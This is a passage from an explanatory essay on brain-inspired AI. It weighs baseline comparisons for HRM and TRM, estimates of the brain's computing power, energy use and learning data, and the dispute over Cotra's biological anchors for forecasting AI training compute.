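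The model also scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with TRM's published 44.6%, but Glass and colleagues tested different rates only on Sudoku. Their work on mazes shows how much a baseline's score can depend on details of its training data. TRM's training data included rotated and reflected mazes, and when a maze had several equally short routes, the code sometimes marked a different route as correct than the test did. When they fixed this, their version of TRM scored 94.5%, up from the published 85.3%. That 9.2-point gain is nearly as large as TRM's original lead over HRM on mazes.

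A weak baseline can also make a test uninformative. Neri and colleagues added a third state, intermediate in speed, to HRM and TRM and found no consistent benefit. But they had only one GPU, and all their models solved almost none of the puzzles exactly, so they rightly left open whether a third state helps.

Much larger models do better than all of these systems on ARC-AGI-1. In 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau listed a version of xAI's Grok 4 at 66.7%, well above HRM and TRM. In ARC Prize's tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026. These newer scores show that a system can solve nearly all of the puzzles without HRM's hierarchy. They don't test the hierarchy itself, because the models also differ from HRM in size, training and almost everything else.

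### Brain-inspired research and the case for scale

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers keep making the mistake of building their understanding of a problem into a program. He said this helps for a while, but then general methods that make better use of growing computing power overtake the program. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He recommended methods such as search and learning, which keep improving as computers do.

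Convolution fits this pattern fairly well, because it helped most when data was scarce. HRM fits it too, because its outer loop, which spends more computation on each puzzle, contributed more than its hierarchy. But Sutton mainly objected to relying on human knowledge about particular problems, such as strategies for chess. Using a general learning mechanism found in the brain would be consistent with his advice. His own field, reinforcement learning, drew on psychologists' studies of how animals learn from rewards.

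Supporters of brain-inspired research also have a different goal, which is to match the physical skills of animals. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave as skilfully as the real one. A robot beaver might have to build a dam. They argued that sensing and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years before language appeared, and that machines remain poor at these older skills. Success on written exams and grid puzzles doesn't answer this argument. But the argument doesn't show which features of an animal's brain a robot needs, so researchers would still have to test each proposed feature against a matched baseline.

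Since 2019, the success of large language models has strengthened the case for scale, but Sutton himself doubts that it vindicates training on human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver argued that such data is running out in important fields and that future systems should learn mainly by acting and observing the results. Zador and colleagues would probably agree with much of this, since animals learn that way.

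In May 2026, Sapient Intelligence (2026) announced HRM-Text, a language model with one billion weights built on the company's hierarchical design, and said it had trained the model on up to 1,000 times less text than leading models use. If the hierarchy produced that reduction, it would be the strongest result yet for a brain-based design at a larger scale. But the claim comes from the company's press release, and Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B* describes the training data as structured public datasets, which may account for some of the reduction. Comparing HRM-Text to an ordinary transformer that has the same number of weights and is trained on the same data with the same amount of computation would show how much the design contributed.

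## Estimating computing power, energy and data from the brain

Some arguments from the brain are about quantities rather than design. People estimate how much computing the brain does, how much energy it uses or how many words a child hears, and treat the result as a guide to what a machine needs. Most of the uncertainty comes from converting brain activity into computer operations, because neurons don't do arithmetic the way chips do.

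### Counting the brain's operations

The usual unit of computing is the floating-point operation, one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. His main method multiplies three quantities:

operations per second = synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × operations per spike

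| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Operations per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Nobody has measured the quantities in the first two rows well. Many older estimates assumed that neurons spike about 100 times a second, which would raise the high figure to 10¹⁹. Carlsmith prefers a much lower rate because spikes use a lot of energy. According to one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings also tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, which makes the average rate look higher than it is.

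The third row is the conversion rule, which can't be read directly from any recording. One operation is enough if a spike matters only because it adds the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. Another estimate allows 40 operations, to cover the rise and fall of the spike's effect. Carlsmith allows 100, to leave room for further complications. He allows about the same again for learning, and gets a similar range for computing when neurons fire. A simple model of a spiking neuron needs 13,000 operations a second, or about 10¹⁵ for 10¹¹ neurons. A model that tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane needs about 10¹⁷ for the same number of neurons.

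Other choices about what to imitate move the total much further:

| Assumption | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Use a seven-layer network to imitate each neuron | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Simulate the random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The seven-layer network comes from a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed one that large to predict the output of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for a high total. A smaller network might make the same predictions, and something that takes a large system to predict can't necessarily do everything that system can. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to predict it.

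The method can also give a figure that is far too high, as Carlsmith shows by applying it to a V100, a graphics chip whose capacity is known. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, and its clock ticks 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one operation per transistor per tick, which gives 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The chip performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Applying the method to neurons could produce the same kind of error if large groups of them jointly represent one quantity, because a machine might need to calculate that quantity only once.

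Another method estimates the brain's computing power from a task that machines already do. An efficient image classifier uses about 10⁹ operations per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so a machine would need about 10¹⁰ operations a second to match them. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1–10% of the brain's neurons. If it only classified pictures, scaling up by the number of neurons would give 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations a second for the whole brain. If classifying pictures used only 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, the estimate would be 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. Nobody knows the right percentage, and Carlsmith gives this method less weight.

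Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is below 10%. He compares the problem to working out how many bricks would be enough to replace an old steel bridge. A better design might need fewer. Having enough computing power also doesn't provide the software. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer could already perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, more than the top of Carlsmith's main range, but nobody had a program that would make it match a person.

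### Comparing a lifetime with a training run

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing used in AI, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and training Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, at about 10²³.

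| Model | Training operations | Multiple of 10²⁴ | Multiple across Carlsmith's main range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10²³ | 0.1 | 0.001 to 10 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 | 0.2 to 2,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 5 to 50,000 |

Whether training GPT-4 took more arithmetic than a brain does in 30 years depends on which brain estimate is used. Training Grok 4 took more than the brain's 30-year total for every estimate in the main range. If that range is right, too little arithmetic during training is a poor explanation for anything Grok 4 does worse than a 30-year-old. But if modeling each neuron really required a seven-layer network, the brain's total would be about 2 × 10³⁰ operations, thousands of times more than Grok 4's.

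The comparison doesn't show that Grok 4 should be as capable as a person, because the number of operations doesn't determine what a system does with them. It also doesn't show that the brain learns 500 times as efficiently. The two systems learn different things, and the brain's total covers everything it does in 30 years, including controlling breathing and balance, while the figure for Grok 4 covers only training. The brain's total is also an estimate of what a computer would need to imitate it, so any doubt about the conversion rule applies to the total too.

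### The dispute over biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used brain estimates in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on how much computing it might take to train a machine with transformative effects on society. She called her reference points biological anchors. One was the computing a brain does over a human lifetime. For others, she assumed a network that used about as many operations per second as a brain and estimated how much training it would need. Another was the total computing done by the nervous systems of all animals over the course of evolution. She weighted the anchors and combined them.

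The anchors based on a brain-sized network need another uncertain assumption about how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance. A training example that takes a day of activity instead of a second requires 86,400 times as much computation. Cotra considered periods from seconds to years, which changes the total by more than seven orders of magnitude even if the brain estimate stays the same.

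In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, objected that machines and brains use computation differently, so we can't estimate how much one needs from how much the other uses. He compared this to energy, arguing that nobody would infer from the brain's 20 watts that a machine as capable as a person becomes possible once computers can draw that much. In the terms used earlier for analogies, his objection is that the anchors give no reason to think computation and ability are linked in the same way in both systems.

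Later evidence partly supports him. Cotra's forecast assumed that better methods would make each operation about 30% more productive every year. Alexander, citing a 2025 review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data, reports that the real figure was about 200%, a tripling each year. Over five years, an operation becomes about 3.7 times as productive at the first rate and 243 times as productive at the second. The same number of operations can therefore produce different levels of ability, even in machines of broadly similar design.

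Cotra based her rate mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She chose a lower rate because she expected slower progress on a broader task. She also warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

Alexander defends the approach on a different point. He interprets Yudkowsky as having expected a new kind of method to make such calculations irrelevant, and argues that none had by 2026. Progress had mostly stayed smooth when measured by computing power adjusted for better methods. This is good evidence that computing power helps predict what the next artificial network can do. It is much weaker evidence for the anchors, because anyone could plot the same trend from artificial networks without an estimate for the brain.

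Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied to Yudkowsky that the report was more useful for setting an upper bound on the computing required than for pinpointing the amount. He argued that the report didn't need to assume engineers would use present methods, because if those methods would work with a certain amount of computing, a better method could only reduce that amount.

That is a better use of brain evidence, and it fits Carlsmith's bridge, but it depends on the "if", because the brain doesn't show that gradient descent would find suitable weights in a network of the same size, however long the training. Yudkowsky had anticipated the idea of a soft upper bound in his essay, and noted that the bound fails if ignorance of how to build such a machine adds enough to the computing power needed. The evolutionary anchor is less exposed to this objection, since evolution did find the human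 brain. But it counts only the computation in nervous systems, and a computer repeating the search would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings.

### Energy

The brain's power use of 20 watts is well established, but its energy efficiency is uncertain because it depends on the same conversion rule. A V100 uses 300 watts to perform 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10¹¹ per joule. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it gets 150 times as many from each joule. At 10¹⁷ operations a second it gets 15,000 times as many, and at 10¹³ it gets only 1.5 times as many, an efficiency that newer chips have surpassed.

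According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules as heat, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. To turn this into a limit on the operations needed to match the brain, Carlsmith has to assume that one operation is enough to replace each erased bit. He finds this plausible, partly because the brain's known mechanisms use far more energy than the minimum for erasing a bit. A single spike in the cortex uses more than 10¹⁰ times as much.

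The V100 uses roughly a billion times the minimum energy that Landauer's principle sets for each operation, so the principle leaves plenty of room for more efficient chips. The brain shows that its own efficiency is physically possible, but that doesn't settle Ramaswamy's claim that no artificial network could ever match it. The figure of 20 watts also doesn't show which feature of the brain saves the energy. Candidates include spikes and storing memory where the computation happens.

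### Data and the genome

A child of 13 has heard or read perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion word fragments, more than 100,000 times as many. The brain therefore shows that a system can learn a language from far less text than today's leading models use.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as data. Carlsmith cites an estimate that each retina sends the brain about 20 million bits a second. Over 13 years, at 14 waking hours a day, that comes to about 6 × 10¹⁴ bytes from one eye. At four bytes per fragment, Llama 3's training text is 6 × 10¹³ bytes. By this measure, the child receives ten times as much data as the model. But much of what the eye sends is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to speak, so vision can't be the whole explanation.

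Children also don't start from random weights. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that much of what animals can do comes from wiring shaped by evolution, and that training an artificial network has to cover some of what evolution did as well as what an animal learns in its lifetime. He also pointed out how little the genome can hold. Its roughly 3 billion letters, at two bits each, come to less than a gigabyte. Listing the targets of 10¹⁴ connections, at about 37 bits each, would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times as much. The genome must therefore supply compact rules for growing and adjusting the brain.

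Zador's point implies that both lifetime totals, the 10²⁴ operations and the 100 million words, leave out part of what it took to produce an adult's abilities. This doesn't mean a machine has to repeat evolution. Even a short rule can take a very long search to find, but engineers may find a different one more quickly.

Researchers have tested how much a network can learn from about as many words as a child gets. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, teams train language models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) reported that, on the challenge's tests of grammar and language understanding, the best entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. These results show that ordinary networks can learn much of a language's grammar from a child-sized amount of text. However, the tests leave out most of what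 large models learn from the rest of their data, such as facts about the world.

The winning design was a modified transformer, so the improvement didn't come from copying the brain. Training it also took a lot of computing, because a network can go over the same text many times. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that in the next round, entries that used more operations in training tended to score higher. A model can therefore learn from as few words as a child hears by using more computation on each word, so its success with little text doesn't show that it learns as a child does.
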